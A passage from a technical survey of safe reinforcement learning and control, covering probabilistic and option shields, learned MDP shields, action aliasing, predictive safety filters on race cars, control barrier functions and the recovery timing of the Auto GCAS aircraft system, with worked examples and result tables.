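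The program can also do this during operation, but it may update the shield only between episodes. If it updated during an episode, it could permit the fatal action on whichever road the car took, and the total risk would be 100 per cent.

In one test, an agent trained only for reward controlled a delivery drone, and the limit on the probability of a crash was 20 per cent.

| Shield | Probability of a crash | Actions permitted |
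|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% |
| No avoidable risk | 0% | 21% |
| Earlier type, with a threshold for each action | 24% | 100% |
| Built during operation | 16% | 54% |
| Built from recorded decisions | 20% | 66% |

The earlier type of shield had no effect here, while the new shields used most or all of the permitted risk. But for an agent that moved the same drone at random, the new shields permitted no more than the strictest shield did. The new shields need tens of thousands of recorded decisions and, like the shields of Pranger and Könighofer, a complete model.

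### Two shields without a model of movement

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) tests two shields that do not need such a model, and compares them with a reward penalty and a cost budget. The tests use LogiCity, a simulated city laid out on a grid.

The simpler shield is a probabilistic logic shield, a method from 2023. The designer writes rules such as "a move is unsafe if it leads into a cell with a pedestrian", and sensors report what is in the neighbouring cells. From these, a program calculates the probability that each action is safe in the next step. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by this number and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

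π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / Σ P(safe | s, b) · π(b | s),

where the sum runs over all actions b.

If a policy is equally likely to choose an action that is 90 per cent safe or one that is 10 per cent safe, its risk is 50 per cent. After reweighting, it chooses the safer action nine times in ten, and its risk falls to 18 per cent. Always choosing the safer action would reduce the risk to 10 per cent. If both actions are 10 per cent safe, reweighting leaves the risk at 90 per cent, so it sets no upper limit on risk.

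The second shield applies the same formula to options, which are fixed sequences of actions that the agent chooses as a whole. Ascari and colleagues defined four by hand, each taking the agent to the next intersection in one direction. The safety of an option is the probability that every move in it is safe. For example, an option with three moves that are 100, 90 and 80 per cent safe is 72 per cent safe.

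A neural network learns these probabilities from observed moves. After each move, the program adjusts the estimate for the present cell towards

(safety of this move) × (1 if the option ends here, otherwise the estimate for the next cell).

In this way, information about a pedestrian at the end of a street spreads back along the street. The formula has no discount factor, so distance does not weaken this information as it weakens the penalties and reachability values in earlier sections. The paper proves that the correct probabilities are the only solution if every option ends within a fixed number of steps.

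However, the estimate covers only the current option. An option that ends safely at an intersection counts as completely safe even if every street from there is dangerous. This shield therefore checks more than one step ahead, but it does not check whether the agent remains in the viability kernel.

### Maps and methods

The agent starts each episode in the same cell and earns 1 point for reaching a fixed goal. It can move in four directions or stop. In half of the episodes it is school time, and pedestrians stand on the shortest route. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, commits a violation or runs out of steps.

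| | Large map | Map with inertia |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 43 × 43 | 23 × 23 |
| Pedestrians at school time | 8 | 3 |
| Permanently forbidden area | Military zone | None |
| Chance that the last move repeats itself | 0 | 30% |
| Step limit | 800 | 250 |

The military zone stretches across two-thirds of the large map, between the start and the goal, so the agent has to make a long detour. On the other map, inertia can carry the agent into a pedestrian even after it has chosen to stop.

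All methods trained for 500,000 steps with PPO, the standard learning algorithm from the Safety Gym experiments. Two versions chose single actions, one without protection and one with the one-step shield. The other five chose options. Of these, one had no protection, one had a penalty for violations, and one had a cost budget enforced by the Lagrangian method. The last two had the option shield, whose network was trained in advance in one version and during the same run in the other. The main results are averages over ten runs with different random seeds.

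### Results

Before the main comparison, Ascari and colleagues tried six penalties, with five runs each. The table gives the average discounted reward at the end and the total number of violations during training.

| Penalty | Large map: reward | Large map: violations | Inertia: reward | Inertia: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 140 | 0.72 | 112 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 144 | 0.69 | 111 |
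| 0.5 | 0.00 | 147 | 0.68 | 110 |
| 0.75 | 0.00 | 139 | 0.70 | 104 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 | 147 | 0.70 | 94 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 145 | 0.68 | 99 |

On the large map, none of the penalties produced a policy that reached the goal. Neither did the one-step shield, although it led to few violations. The cost budget worked only with some settings. With the best of these, over three runs, the agent earned 0.60, which corresponds to reaching the goal in about 100 steps, and had 773 violations on the way. When the multiplier rose faster, the agent had fewer violations but often failed to reach the goal.

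Both versions of the option shield solved the large map. The version that learned in advance had almost no violations, while the version that learned during the run had 83 per cent fewer violations than the agent with a cost budget and 87 per cent fewer than the agent with options but no protection.

On the map with inertia, every method learned to reach the goal by a nearly optimal route. The option shield had 98 per cent fewer violations than the one-step shield when its network was trained in advance, and 75 per cent fewer when it was trained during the run. Compared with the penalty, it had 99 and 79 per cent fewer violations, respectively.

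### What the penalty sweep tests

The penalties never exceeded the reward for reaching the goal, but their size probably doesn't explain why they failed on the large map. A violation there ends the episode and forfeits the reward, so the best policy avoids violations even without a penalty. The satellite in the section on penalties was in a similar position when only the target state earned a reward.

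The agent with options learned to reach the goal when there was no penalty, but not when the penalty was 0.1. A likely reason is that an agent is penalized many times before it first finds a distant goal, so standing still, which gives zero reward, looks better than exploring. A penalty above 1 would probably make this worse. Penalties between 0 and 0.1 might have worked, but the sweep did not include any.

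On the map with inertia, violations fell somewhat as the penalty rose, although the results for penalties of 0.9 and 1.0 are too close to tell apart. A larger penalty might have reduced violations further, but the experiment tested no penalty above 1.

The totals for the large map are also hard to compare, because the agents completed different numbers of episodes. An agent that never reaches the goal spends 800 steps on every episode without a violation, so it has fewer than 800 episodes in the whole run. If such an agent has 140 violations in total, nearly one in five of its episodes ended in a violation. An agent that reaches the goal in 100 steps can complete several thousand episodes in the same run. The agent with the cost budget may therefore have been no more dangerous per episode than the penalised agents, despite its much higher total.

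### What the comparison of shields tests

On the large map, a one-step check is enough to prevent violations because movement is predictable, stopping is always safe and the sensors make no errors. The map is therefore a poor test of the value of looking further ahead. The agent's difficulty there is finding a distant goal by trial and error, and options make this easier because a single choice takes the agent to the next intersection.

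The map with inertia is a better test because a one-step shield there can approve a move after which the agent may fail to stop. But the reductions of 98 and 75 per cent come from comparing an agent that chooses shielded options with one that chooses shielded single actions, so some of the reduction may come from the options themselves. An agent that drives from one intersection to the next makes fewer random moves near pedestrians than one that chooses a direction in every cell. A fairer test would give the option agent a shield that checks only the first move of each option.

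The options also contain knowledge of the map, because someone had to choose intersections as the decision points. Ascari and colleagues leave learning the options to future work.

The 98 per cent result depends on learning in advance, which requires separate data. The paper does not report how many moves the network observed beforehand or how many violations occurred during that collection. The published totals appear to cover only the 500,000 steps of the main run. The earlier violations do no harm in a simulator, but they could on a real street. The 75 per cent reduction is therefore the better estimate for a system that has to learn in the place where it operates.

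The network's input is also incomplete. It includes the agent's position and whether it is school time, but not the previous move, which inertia repeats. The network therefore has to give the same estimate whether the agent arrived heading towards the pedestrians or from the side.

### Learning the probabilities for a shield

A designer may know which states can follow each action without knowing how likely each state is. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate these probabilities while the agent learns. Their program counts the outcomes of each action and calculates a range for every probability. It then builds a shield from the worst values within the ranges, and repeats the calculation every 1,000 episodes. The shield permits an action if the agent can avoid failure for the next 100 steps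 with at least 95 per cent probability. If no action qualifies, it permits those that are nearly as safe as the safest one.

At first the ranges are so wide that almost everything appears unsafe. An agent that always followed the shield might never collect the data needed to relax it. The agent therefore takes a random action in 5 per cent of its steps, whether or not the shield permits it. This improves the later shield but causes some avoidable violations during training.

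The comparison included an unshielded agent that lost points for each violation. The table shows how the final policies performed in five simulated tasks, averaged over 100 repetitions.

| Task | Penalty: reward | Penalty: unsafe episodes | Learned shield: reward | Learned shield: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 14.4 | 7.3% | 14.9 | 8.3% |
| Ant passing a predator | 6.6 | 9.0% | 5.3 | 4.4% |
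| Ground with sinkholes | 65.6 | 3.7% | 57.1 | 3.7% |
| Choice between two roads | 9.6 | 40.1% | 5.1 | 0.0% |
| Flight near a gravity well | 30.4 | 99.2% | 8.3 | 4.0% |

The shield made a large difference in the last two tasks, where dangerous behaviour earned more reward. In the aircraft task it did slightly worse than the penalty. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent visits its first acceptable route often, so the ranges for that route become narrow and it looks safer than alternatives the agent has hardly tried. The shield then keeps the agent on this route even if a safer one exists.

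The penalised agent was a weaker baseline than it could have been. Its penalty differed between tasks, and the paper reports no search for the best value. With the agent's discount factor of 0.9, a 1,000-point penalty 75 steps ahead would count for less than half a point. The high failure rates show that the penalties used were too small.

The task with two roads also shows how far ahead a shield must look. The agent chooses between a safe road and a dangerous one with a higher reward, then follows it for 100 steps. With a look-ahead of 6, 12, 25, 50 or 75 steps, the shielded agent chose the dangerous road and failed in 40.1 per cent of episodes, exactly as often as without a shield. With a look-ahead of 100 steps or more, it always chose the safe road. The paper describes a risk of slipping at each step, but if that risk were constant and added up to 40 per cent, it would pass the 5 per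 cent threshold long before step 75, so most of the danger must lie near the end of the road.

Near the gravity well, safety improved gradually as the look-ahead lengthened, but the reward fell. Going from 6 steps to 100 reduced unsafe episodes from 47 to 4 per cent and the reward from 24.6 to 8.3. At 200 steps, 1.5 per cent of episodes were unsafe and the reward was 1.2.

### Action aliasing and dependence on the shield

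A policy trained behind a shield may never learn to be safe without it. Suppose the car from the first section is 12 metres from the wall at speed 5, where braking is the only safe action. If the policy proposes to hold its speed or accelerate, a post-shield applies the brakes instead. All three proposals therefore lead to the same executed action, and the learning algorithm cannot distinguish between them. Researchers call this problem action aliasing.

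If the policy proposes the three actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, its expected return is

(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) · Q(brake) = Q(brake),

where Q(brake) is the return after braking. The probabilities always add up to 1, so changing them makes no difference to the return, and the algorithm has no reason to make braking more likely. If an engineer later removes the shield, the car may drive into the wall. Pranger and Könighofer mention a related drawback, which is that replacing actions can bias the learning signal.

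A pre-shield avoids replacing actions, because the policy chooses only among permitted ones. But the policy then gets no experience of the forbidden actions, so its preferences among them remain arbitrary. The reweighting formula has the same weakness when an action is certainly unsafe. The action's safety is 0, so its probability drops out of both the numerator and denominator, and the policy receives no signal to avoid it. If the action is 10 per cent safe, some of the signal remains.

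If a designer deducts points whenever the shield intervenes, the three proposals differ again. The designer must again decide how large the penalty should be, but a poor choice now affects only which actions the policy tends to propose, because the shield still prevents the crash. Alternatively, the system can learn from the action it carried out. The algorithm that Brorholt and colleagues use does this, and because some of its random actions ignore the shield, it also learns what blocked actions lead to, but commits real violations in the process.

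Depending on a shield does no harm as long as the shield stays in place and works. Heck and colleagues define safety for the policy and the shield together, so their guarantee does not cover the policy alone. The LogiCity results come from agents that had their shields throughout training. They do not show how those agents would drive if a sensor failed and the shield no longer detected a pedestrian.

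## Predictive safety filters on a race car

The shields in the last section rely on tables or probabilities computed before or between runs. A table is impractical for a race car because the car's position, heading, forward and sideways speed and rate of turn all vary continuously. A predictive safety filter, introduced in the first section, searches for a safe plan while the car is driving. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) built such a filter for a remote-controlled car at 1:28 scale. To their knowledge, this was the first experiment with such a filter on a system this fast and strongly nonlinear.

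### One control cycle

Eighty times a second, a human driver or a learned policy proposes an action u_d, which consists of a steering angle and a drive command (negative for braking). The filter then looks for a plan of N actions, u₀ to u_{N−1}, that solves

minimise ‖u_d − u₀‖²

under the following conditions.

- The plan starts from the car's present state, and each later state follows from a model of the car's motion.
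- Every planned state keeps the car on the track, and every action is within the limits of the steering and the motor.
- The last state, x_N, lies in the terminal set, an invariant set that the designers computed in advance.

The car carries out only u₀, the first action of the plan. In the next cycle, the filter receives a new proposal and plans again from the new state. If a plan that begins with the proposed action u_d meets all the conditions, the objective is 0 and the filter passes u_d on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter sends the car the action closest to u_d that can begin a safe plan.

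Tearle and colleagues added a small penalty for rapid changes between successive actions, because otherwise the commands can fluctuate between the driver's and the filter's when the car runs along the edge of the track. *Chronos and CRS* (2022), which describes a later miniature car and its software, includes a filter with the same objective and terminal condition.

In the experiments, the filter planned 60 steps (0.75 seconds) ahead. Its model included the sideways forces on the tyres, which largely determine where a fast car goes in a bend. The filter tested whether the car was on the track by checking the two front corners of a rectangle drawn around the car.

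### Why one feasible plan leads to the next

Suppose the car from the first section drives at 5 metres per second, 18 metres from the wall, and the filter plans six one-second steps ahead. The terminal set consists of the standstill states. The policy proposes to hold speed. If the car holds speed for one step and then brakes for five, it covers 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 15 metres and stops 3 metres from the wall, so the filter lets it hold speed.

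A second later the car is 13 metres from the wall, still at speed 5. The filter can build a new plan without searching, because the old plan's five braking actions still bring the car to a stop and the car can stay parked for the sixth step. If the policy proposes to hold speed again, the car would need 15 metres to stop, so the filter brakes instead.

The general argument has the same steps.

1. At present the filter has a plan u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} that leads through the states x₁, x₂, …, x_N. It breaks no constraint, and x_N lies in the terminal set.
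2. The car carries out u₀ and, if the model is correct, arrives at x₁.
3. The remaining actions u₁ to u_{N−1} lead from x₁ to x_N, and the filter has already checked that they break no constraint.
4. Since the terminal set is invariant, some permitted action leads from x_N to another state in the set. The filter can add this action to the end.
5. The result is a plan of N actions from x₁ that meets every condition.

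If a plan exists when the car starts, one therefore exists in every later cycle. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility. If the computer fails to find a new plan in time, the car can fall back on the rest of the previous plan and then on the controller that keeps it in the terminal set.

Without a terminal set, step 4 fails. If the filter only checks that the car won't crash in the next three steps, then at gap 13 and speed 5 it allows a plan to hold speed for one step and brake for two, which leaves the car 1 metre from the wall at speed 3. One second later the car is at gap 8 and speed 5, and three steps of full braking cover 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 metres, which is more than the gap. The car can still take the last two actions of the old plan without crashing, but no third action avoids the wall.

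With a terminal set, a short horizon makes the filter restrictive instead of unsafe. If the car has to reach standstill within three steps, no plan exists at speeds above 3, so the filter keeps the car slow from the start. Designers can make the filter less restrictive by planning further ahead or enlarging the terminal set. The filter's safe set consists of the states from which some plan reaches the terminal set within the horizon. The filter tests one state at a time by searching for a plan from it, and never computes the whole set. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* therefore classes predictive filters as implicit safety certificates.

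### The terminal set on the track

Tearle and colleagues did not require the racing car to stop. Their terminal set is built around driving along the centre line at a constant speed. For each bend there is one combination of steering, motor command, sideways speed and rate of turn with which the car can do this. A plan that had to end in exactly this state would be very restrictive, so they enlarged it to an ellipsoid of nearby states,

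x̄ᵀ P x̄ ≤ 1,

where x̄ lists how far the car deviates from steady driving in its lateral position, heading, forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. The matrix P determines the size and shape of the ellipsoid. A simple controller that corrects each deviation in proportion to its size keeps the car inside.

They used simplified linear equations to compute the largest ellipsoid that worked with one such controller for 21 curvatures, from a tight left-hand bend to a tight right-hand one. They then ran an optimisation to find a state in the ellipsoid from which the full model would leave it. A thousand searches from random starting points found none. This is good evidence but not a proof, since each search can settle on a local worst case and miss a more serious one.

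The proof of recursive feasibility also has a gap where a straight meets a bend. Steady driving in the bend requires a different steering angle and rate of turn, so the ellipsoid shifts suddenly. A car near the edge of the old ellipsoid may lie outside the new one, and then step 4 does not hold. Tearle and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found that the car could cope with the change in practice, which they attribute to the caution built into the linear design. The filter chose the curvature for the terminal set by a rule of thumb, taking it from a point on the track ahead whose distance depended on the driver's requested torque.

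### Soft constraints and slack variables

If a disturbance pushes the car slightly over the edge of the track, no plan satisfies the constraints and the solver has no answer. Predictive controllers therefore often use soft constraints. The requirement e ≤ t, where e is the car's distance from the centre line and t its limit, becomes

e ≤ t + s, with s ≥ 0.

The slack variable s measures the constraint violation, and the objective penalizes it. The solver can then always return a plan, even when some violation is unavoidable.

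The form of the penalty determines whether the filter breaks constraints even when it could keep them. Suppose the policy proposes a drive command of 5, but the car stays on the track only if the command u is 3 or less. With a hard constraint, the filter chooses 3. With a soft constraint, it minimises (5 − u)² plus either ρ · s or ρ · s², where s is the amount by which u exceeds 3. The table shows the command it chooses.

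| Weight ρ | Linear penalty ρ · s | Quadratic penalty ρ · s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 99 | 3 | 3.02 |

A linear penalty gives the exact answer once its weight ρ reaches 4. Raising the command past the limit by a small amount δ improves the first term by about 4δ and adds a linear penalty of ρ · δ, so a violation brings no net improvement when the weight is 4 or more. A quadratic penalty adds only ρ · δ², which is smaller than 4δ when δ is small enough, so some violation remains however large the weight. The two forms agree if the proposal is already safe, because a violation then doesn't improve the first term.

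The threshold of 4 is the Lagrange multiplier in the hard-constrained problem, the quantity that the algorithms in Safety Gym adjust during training. It depends on the proposed command and rises to 14 when that command is 10, so the designer needs a weight large enough for the worst proposal in the worst state. In a problem as nonlinear as racing, the solver may also stop at a local optimum, and the equivalence then holds only near that solution.

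This linear penalty is closely related to the exact penalties in the section on penalising failure, but it grows with the size of the violation, whereas a crash penalty is a single fixed amount. If the motor could not reduce the command below 4, the hard-constrained problem would have no solution. The soft version would have the solution 4, with a violation of 1.

Tearle and colleagues softened the track limits and the terminal condition but kept hard limits on the steering and motor, which no optimisation can change. They do not state the form or weight of their penalty. The formal guarantee applies to the version with hard constraints, since a plan with positive slack may end outside the terminal set.

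### Results with a driver and a learned policy

The car drove on a track 0.80 metres wide. Cameras measured its position, and a laptop computed the safe actions and sent them by radio. In one test a person steered with a joystick. The person drove normally at first, and the filter passed the commands almost unchanged. The driver then deliberately failed to turn at corners and swerved towards the wall, and the filter corrected the steering and throttle. The car stayed on the track for the whole lap.

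In another test, the filter protected a neural network while it learned to race by imitating an expert controller that plans for the fastest progress around the track. After each episode, the expert supplied the best action for every state the car had visited, and the network trained on these examples along with the earlier ones. During the first episode, the network tried to cut corners, and the filter often had to intervene. By the fourth or fifth episode (the paper gives both numbers), major interventions had almost disappeared and the car drove close to the expert's line.

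This training method avoids the action aliasing described in the last section. The network learns from the expert's action rather than from the reward that follows the filter's correction, so it receives a useful signal even where the filter overrides the network's action.

The evidence is mostly a demonstration. The paper plots one lap with the human driver and two training episodes. It does not report the car's speed or the number of interventions, and it includes no runs without the filter for comparison.

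### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the search for a plan with a condition on the next instant. The designer supplies a function h that is 0 or more on a chosen set of safe states and negative elsewhere. In discrete time, a common form of the condition is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(present state),

with α between 0 and 1. The filter applies the action closest to the proposal that meets this condition. After k steps, h is at least (1 − α)ᵏ times its starting value, so it can approach 0 but cannot become negative.

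For the car approaching a wall, h can be the distance that would remain after full braking, which is the gap minus v(v − 1)/2. With a gap of 30 and a speed of 5, h is 20. The table shows which actions the condition permits.

| Action | h after one second | α = 1 (at least 0) | α = 0.5 (at least 10) | α = 0.2 (at least 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hold | 15 | Yes | Yes | No |
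| Accelerate | 9 | Yes | No | No |

With α = 1 the condition is essentially the one-step check against the viability kernel. Smaller values make the car slow down earlier and more gradually.

The condition is useful only if there is always an available action that satisfies it. This holds for the remaining distance, h, because full braking leaves h unchanged. The states where h is 0 or more therefore form an invariant set, which the car can stay in by braking. The reachability value from the Safety Gym section has the same property once its sign is reversed.

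### Why distance alone fails

A designer might choose the gap as h, since the gap must stay positive. With α = 0.5, the next gap must then be at least half the present one. At gap 12 and speed 5, the car may accelerate to speed 6, because the next gap is 6. The following gap must then be at least 3, but even full braking reduces it to 1. No action satisfies the condition, and the car hits the wall a second later.

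The controller sets the acceleration, which changes the speed only a little in each step. In continuous time, the gap shrinks at a rate equal to the speed, and the acceleration doesn't appear in this rate. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* illustrates the same problem with a simulated car on a race track, where the distance to the edge depends on position but the controls change only the speed and the rate of turn.

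High-order barrier functions address this by adding a condition on how fast the distance may fall. For the car and the wall, the added condition is

γ · gap − speed ≥ 0,

and the acceleration does affect how this quantity changes. But the method ignores the limits of the actuators. With γ = 2, a car 12 metres from the wall may travel at 24 metres per second, from which full braking in the example takes 276 metres. The overview used the same value of γ on its race track, where the car could change its speed by at most 1 metre per second in each second. The resulting set included many states from which the car could not stay on the track.

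Backup barrier functions take account of these limits. A program simulates a fixed emergency manoeuvre from the present state. The state counts as safe if the manoeuvre breaks no constraint and ends in a known invariant set. The overview's car cannot stop because it has a minimum speed, so its emergency manoeuvre is to slow almost to that minimum while turning away from the edge. A predictive filter works similarly but searches among all possible manoeuvres. With the same terminal set and horizon, it can therefore accept every state the fixed manoeuvre shows to be safe, and usually more.

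Barrier functions are attractive mainly because they are quick to apply. For many mechanical systems, the continuous-time version requires solving only a small quadratic program, which sometimes has an explicit solution. Finding a valid h is the hard part. Computing the largest safe set numerically for the overview's car, which has five state variables, took a grid of about 159 million points.

### A learned barrier on a full-size car

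A safety filter can look only at the next instant without disadvantage if h already accounts for the consequences of later steps. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, trained a neural network to approximate such a function for a full-size electric car. They trained it on trajectories that only just stay on the track, because these mark the boundary of the safe set.

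A human driver then raced the car around an oval with 20-metre straights and 12-metre-radius turns. The filter let the driver accelerate on the straights and cut the requested torque by more than 1,200 newton-metres before the turns, slowing the car from 13.5 to 9.7 metres per second. Following the centre line of a turn would require a sideways acceleration of about 1.5 times gravity at the higher speed and about 0.8 times gravity at the lower one, so a filter that reacted only at the edge of the track would have acted too late.

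The filter also corrected the steering by up to 0.6 radians (34 degrees) at the wheels. The car stayed on the track throughout the experiment. In one turn the driver steered too little, and a later simulation showed that the car would have left the track if it had followed the driver's commands.

The guarantee is weaker than that of an exact barrier function, because the network may misjudge the boundary. In tests, two-layer networks had a failure rate of 66 per cent after 30,000 rounds of training with ordinary sampling and 30 per cent with the new sampling. Longer training reduced the rate to about 8 per cent. Failures became more frequent as the required look-ahead grew. With the new sampling, the rate rose from 16 per cent at 4.5 seconds to 36 per cent at 6 seconds.

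### Computing time and model error

A predictive filter must solve a nonlinear problem before the next action is due. The miniature car ran at 80 cycles per second, which left its computer 12.5 milliseconds for each plan. Tearle and colleagues met this limit with a solver that partly improves the plan in each cycle and continues from there in the next. The learned barrier of Dallas and colleagues needed about 3 milliseconds because most of the calculation took place during training.

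The proof of recursive feasibility assumes that the car arrives exactly where the model predicted. Suppose instead that the car may travel up to 0.6 metres farther than predicted in each second of movement. The plan from gap 18 has five seconds of movement and was meant to stop the car 3 metres from the wall. In the worst case, the errors add up to 3 metres and the car reaches the wall, so the filter must not let the car hold its speed.

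Schoellig and colleagues describe two ways to account for such errors. A robust filter assumes a bound on the error and keeps enough distance for the worst case, which can make it very cautious. A stochastic filter estimates the probability of each error and keeps the risk of a violation low, but the estimate can be overconfident if the designer chose the wrong form of model. Tearle and colleagues instead used a filter that planned as if the model were exact, and relied on frequent replanning and soft constraints to handle the errors.

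### A car that is safe but stuck

A parked car satisfies every constraint about staying on the track. If the policy keeps proposing a blocked route, a filter that changes each action as little as possible may therefore stop the car and leave it there.

Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, studied this problem in simulated parking. Their learned policy proposed four manoeuvres at a time, one for each parking space, and gave each a weight. An ordinary filter follows only the manoeuvre with the highest weight. The new filter searches for a safe plan x that maximises

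α₁ · p₁(x) + α₂ · p₂(x) + α₃ · p₃(x) + α₄ · p₄(x),

where α is the weight of a manoeuvre and p(x) is a bell-shaped score that is high if x lies close to it. If a wall blocks the favourite, the best safe plan may lie near another manoeuvre, and the filter changes to that one without a separate rule for switching.

They compared this filter with the ordinary one and with a method that filters all four manoeuvres separately and picks the result with the highest reward. The table shows the number of runs, out of 50, in which the car reached a parking space. In half the scenarios, a wall blocked the side that the policy initially preferred.

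| Filter | Blocked, 1-second plan | Blocked, 2-second plan | Open, 1-second plan | Open, 2-second plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite manoeuvre only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Four separate filters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Combined filter | 48 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

None of the filtered cars collided with anything, so every car that failed stayed safe but did not reach a space. With four manoeuvres and a two-second plan, the combined filter took about 80 milliseconds per step, within the simulation's 100-millisecond time step. The separate filters took 237 milliseconds in the blocked layout and 351 in the open one.

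This filter has no terminal set, and Jun and Joa say it does not guarantee recursive feasibility. The simulation hardly tests that weakness. In the model, the car reaches any commanded speed at the next time step, so it can stop from full speed within a tenth of a second. Stopping is therefore almost always a safe option, which probably explains why there were no collisions. A real car needs room to brake, and the three-step example above shows what can happen without a terminal set. Jun and Joa name terminal sets and backup policies as future work.

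A designer can also make progress a constraint. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes liveness filters, which ensure that a system reaches a target by a deadline. In one example, a rocket must reach a landing pad within one second. The ordinary controller may act freely while the rocket is in a state from which it can still arrive in time. At the boundary of this set of states, the filter takes over and steers towards the pad. The method imposes a viability constraint with a deadline, which a controller that only hovers would violate.

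Borquez and colleagues also point out that filters which intervene only at the boundary make the motion jerky, because they switch abruptly between the ordinary action and the strongest possible correction. Two of the three filters they propose smooth the transition.

### A constraint that holds while another variable diverges

A filter can keep its own constraint while a variable that the constraint does not mention grows without limit. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, show this with three variables that change at the following rates:

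rate of x₁ = x₂

rate of x₂ = u

rate of x₃ = 3x₁ + x₂ + a · x₃.

The controller chooses u, and the safety constraint is x₁ ≥ 0. Without a filter, the controller brings the system to rest for both a = −1 and a = 1. With a barrier filter, x₁ stays at 0 or above in both cases. For a = −1 the other variables also settle, but for a = 1 the hidden variable x₃ diverges.

The cause is the limit that the filter puts on how fast x₁ may fall. With the settings in the paper, the filter ensures that

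x₁ ≥ 0 and 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.

Adding the two gives 3x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, so the filter never lets the first two variables push x₃ downwards. If a = 1 and x₃ is positive, x₃ then grows at a rate of at least x₃, which multiplies it by at least 2.7 in each unit of time and by at least about 22,000 in ten units. If a = −1, x₃ shrinks on its own, so the lack of a downward push does no harm.

The safety constraint alone does not always force this outcome. If x₃ is positive but smaller than x₁, a controller with strong enough actuators could let x₁ fall quickly, push x₃ down and still keep x₁ above 0. The barrier condition does not allow x₁ to fall that quickly. Choi and colleagues note that their filter intervenes even where the original controller would have kept x₁ non-negative.

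Control engineers call a system minimum phase if its hidden variables settle on their own while the controller holds the output at zero. Choi and colleagues extend this idea to barrier filters, which only have to keep the output, h, from becoming negative. They prove that all variables stay bounded if a suitable controller can stabilise the hidden variables while satisfying the barrier condition, and if the filter lets h change fast enough.

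In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the filter had to keep the pole within 60 degrees of upright. A simple version kept the pole within this limit but let the cart drift away. A controller that also stabilised the cart kept everything bounded with a rate setting of 10, but with a setting of 2 the cart still drifted. In another version, a second motor turned the pole directly, and adding a stability condition to the filter stopped the drift. The theory assumes that the controller can apply unlimited force, so the faster settings may be impossible with real motors.

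A viability kernel has the same problem if the designer leaves a variable out of the failure set. If the cart runs on a rail of limited length, reaching either end must also count as a failure. The kernel then excludes states from which the cart can keep the pole up only by running off the rail. The race car's filter limits such drift through its terminal set, which requires every plan to end with a sideways speed and rate of turn close to those of steady driving.

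## Auto GCAS: taking over at the last moment that recovery is possible

The race car's filter searches for a new plan in every control cycle, whereas the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) of US fighter aircraft checks a single manoeuvre. This manoeuvre rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up at 5 g, with lift equal to five times its weight. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed it with the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, the system entered service on the F-16 in 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019. It protects pilots who might otherwise fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness, lost their sense of which way is up, or concentrated too hard on a target.

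### Predicting the recovery

While the pilot flies, a computer continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if recovery began immediately, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. The autopilot takes over when the predicted path touches the terrain, as Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot gets control back.

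Auto GCAS works out the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and motion sensors and reads the height of the terrain from the map, rather than sensing the ground ahead. Trombetta's *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* (2016) reports tests of a related system for larger aircraft, using a map that gives a height about every 90 metres, accurate to about 9 metres. An older map had errors of hundreds of feet in places. The prediction therefore needs a margin for errors in the map and in the aircraft's position.

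### The latest safe moment in a dive

Suppose an aircraft dives towards flat ground at a constant speed V and an angle θ below the horizontal. Once its wings are level, it pulls up with lift equal to n times its weight. The dive angle then shrinks at the rate

g · (n − cos θ)/V,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, while the aircraft loses height at the rate V · sin θ. Together these give the height lost before it flies level:

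(V²/g) · ln[(n − cos θ)/(n − 1)].

An aircraft in a 45-degree dive at 800 feet per second (474 knots) loses 1,405 feet of altitude during a 5 g pull-up. If it first needs 2 seconds to roll upright and build up the pull, and keeps diving at the same angle during that time, it loses another 1,131 feet. The recovery must therefore begin at 2,536 feet or higher.

| Dive angle | Feet lost in the first 2 seconds | Feet lost in the pull-up | Lowest height to begin | Time to impact from there without a recovery |
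|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 800 | 655 | 1,455 feet | 3.6 seconds |
| 45° | 1,131 | 1,405 | 2,536 feet | 4.5 seconds |
| 60° | 1,386 | 2,341 | 3,727 feet | 5.4 seconds |

In a 45-degree dive from 10,000 feet, the pilot would keep control for the first 13 seconds. If the recovery began one second later, the aircraft would be 566 feet too low and would hit the ground. The height lost in the pull-up grows with the square of the speed, so an aircraft flying 25 per cent faster loses 56 per cent more height.

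*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) shows the same timing in a simulation that starts at 1,000 metres. Its system did nothing for the first four seconds of the dive, then commanded the roll and pull-up at full strength.

### A smaller set than the viability kernel

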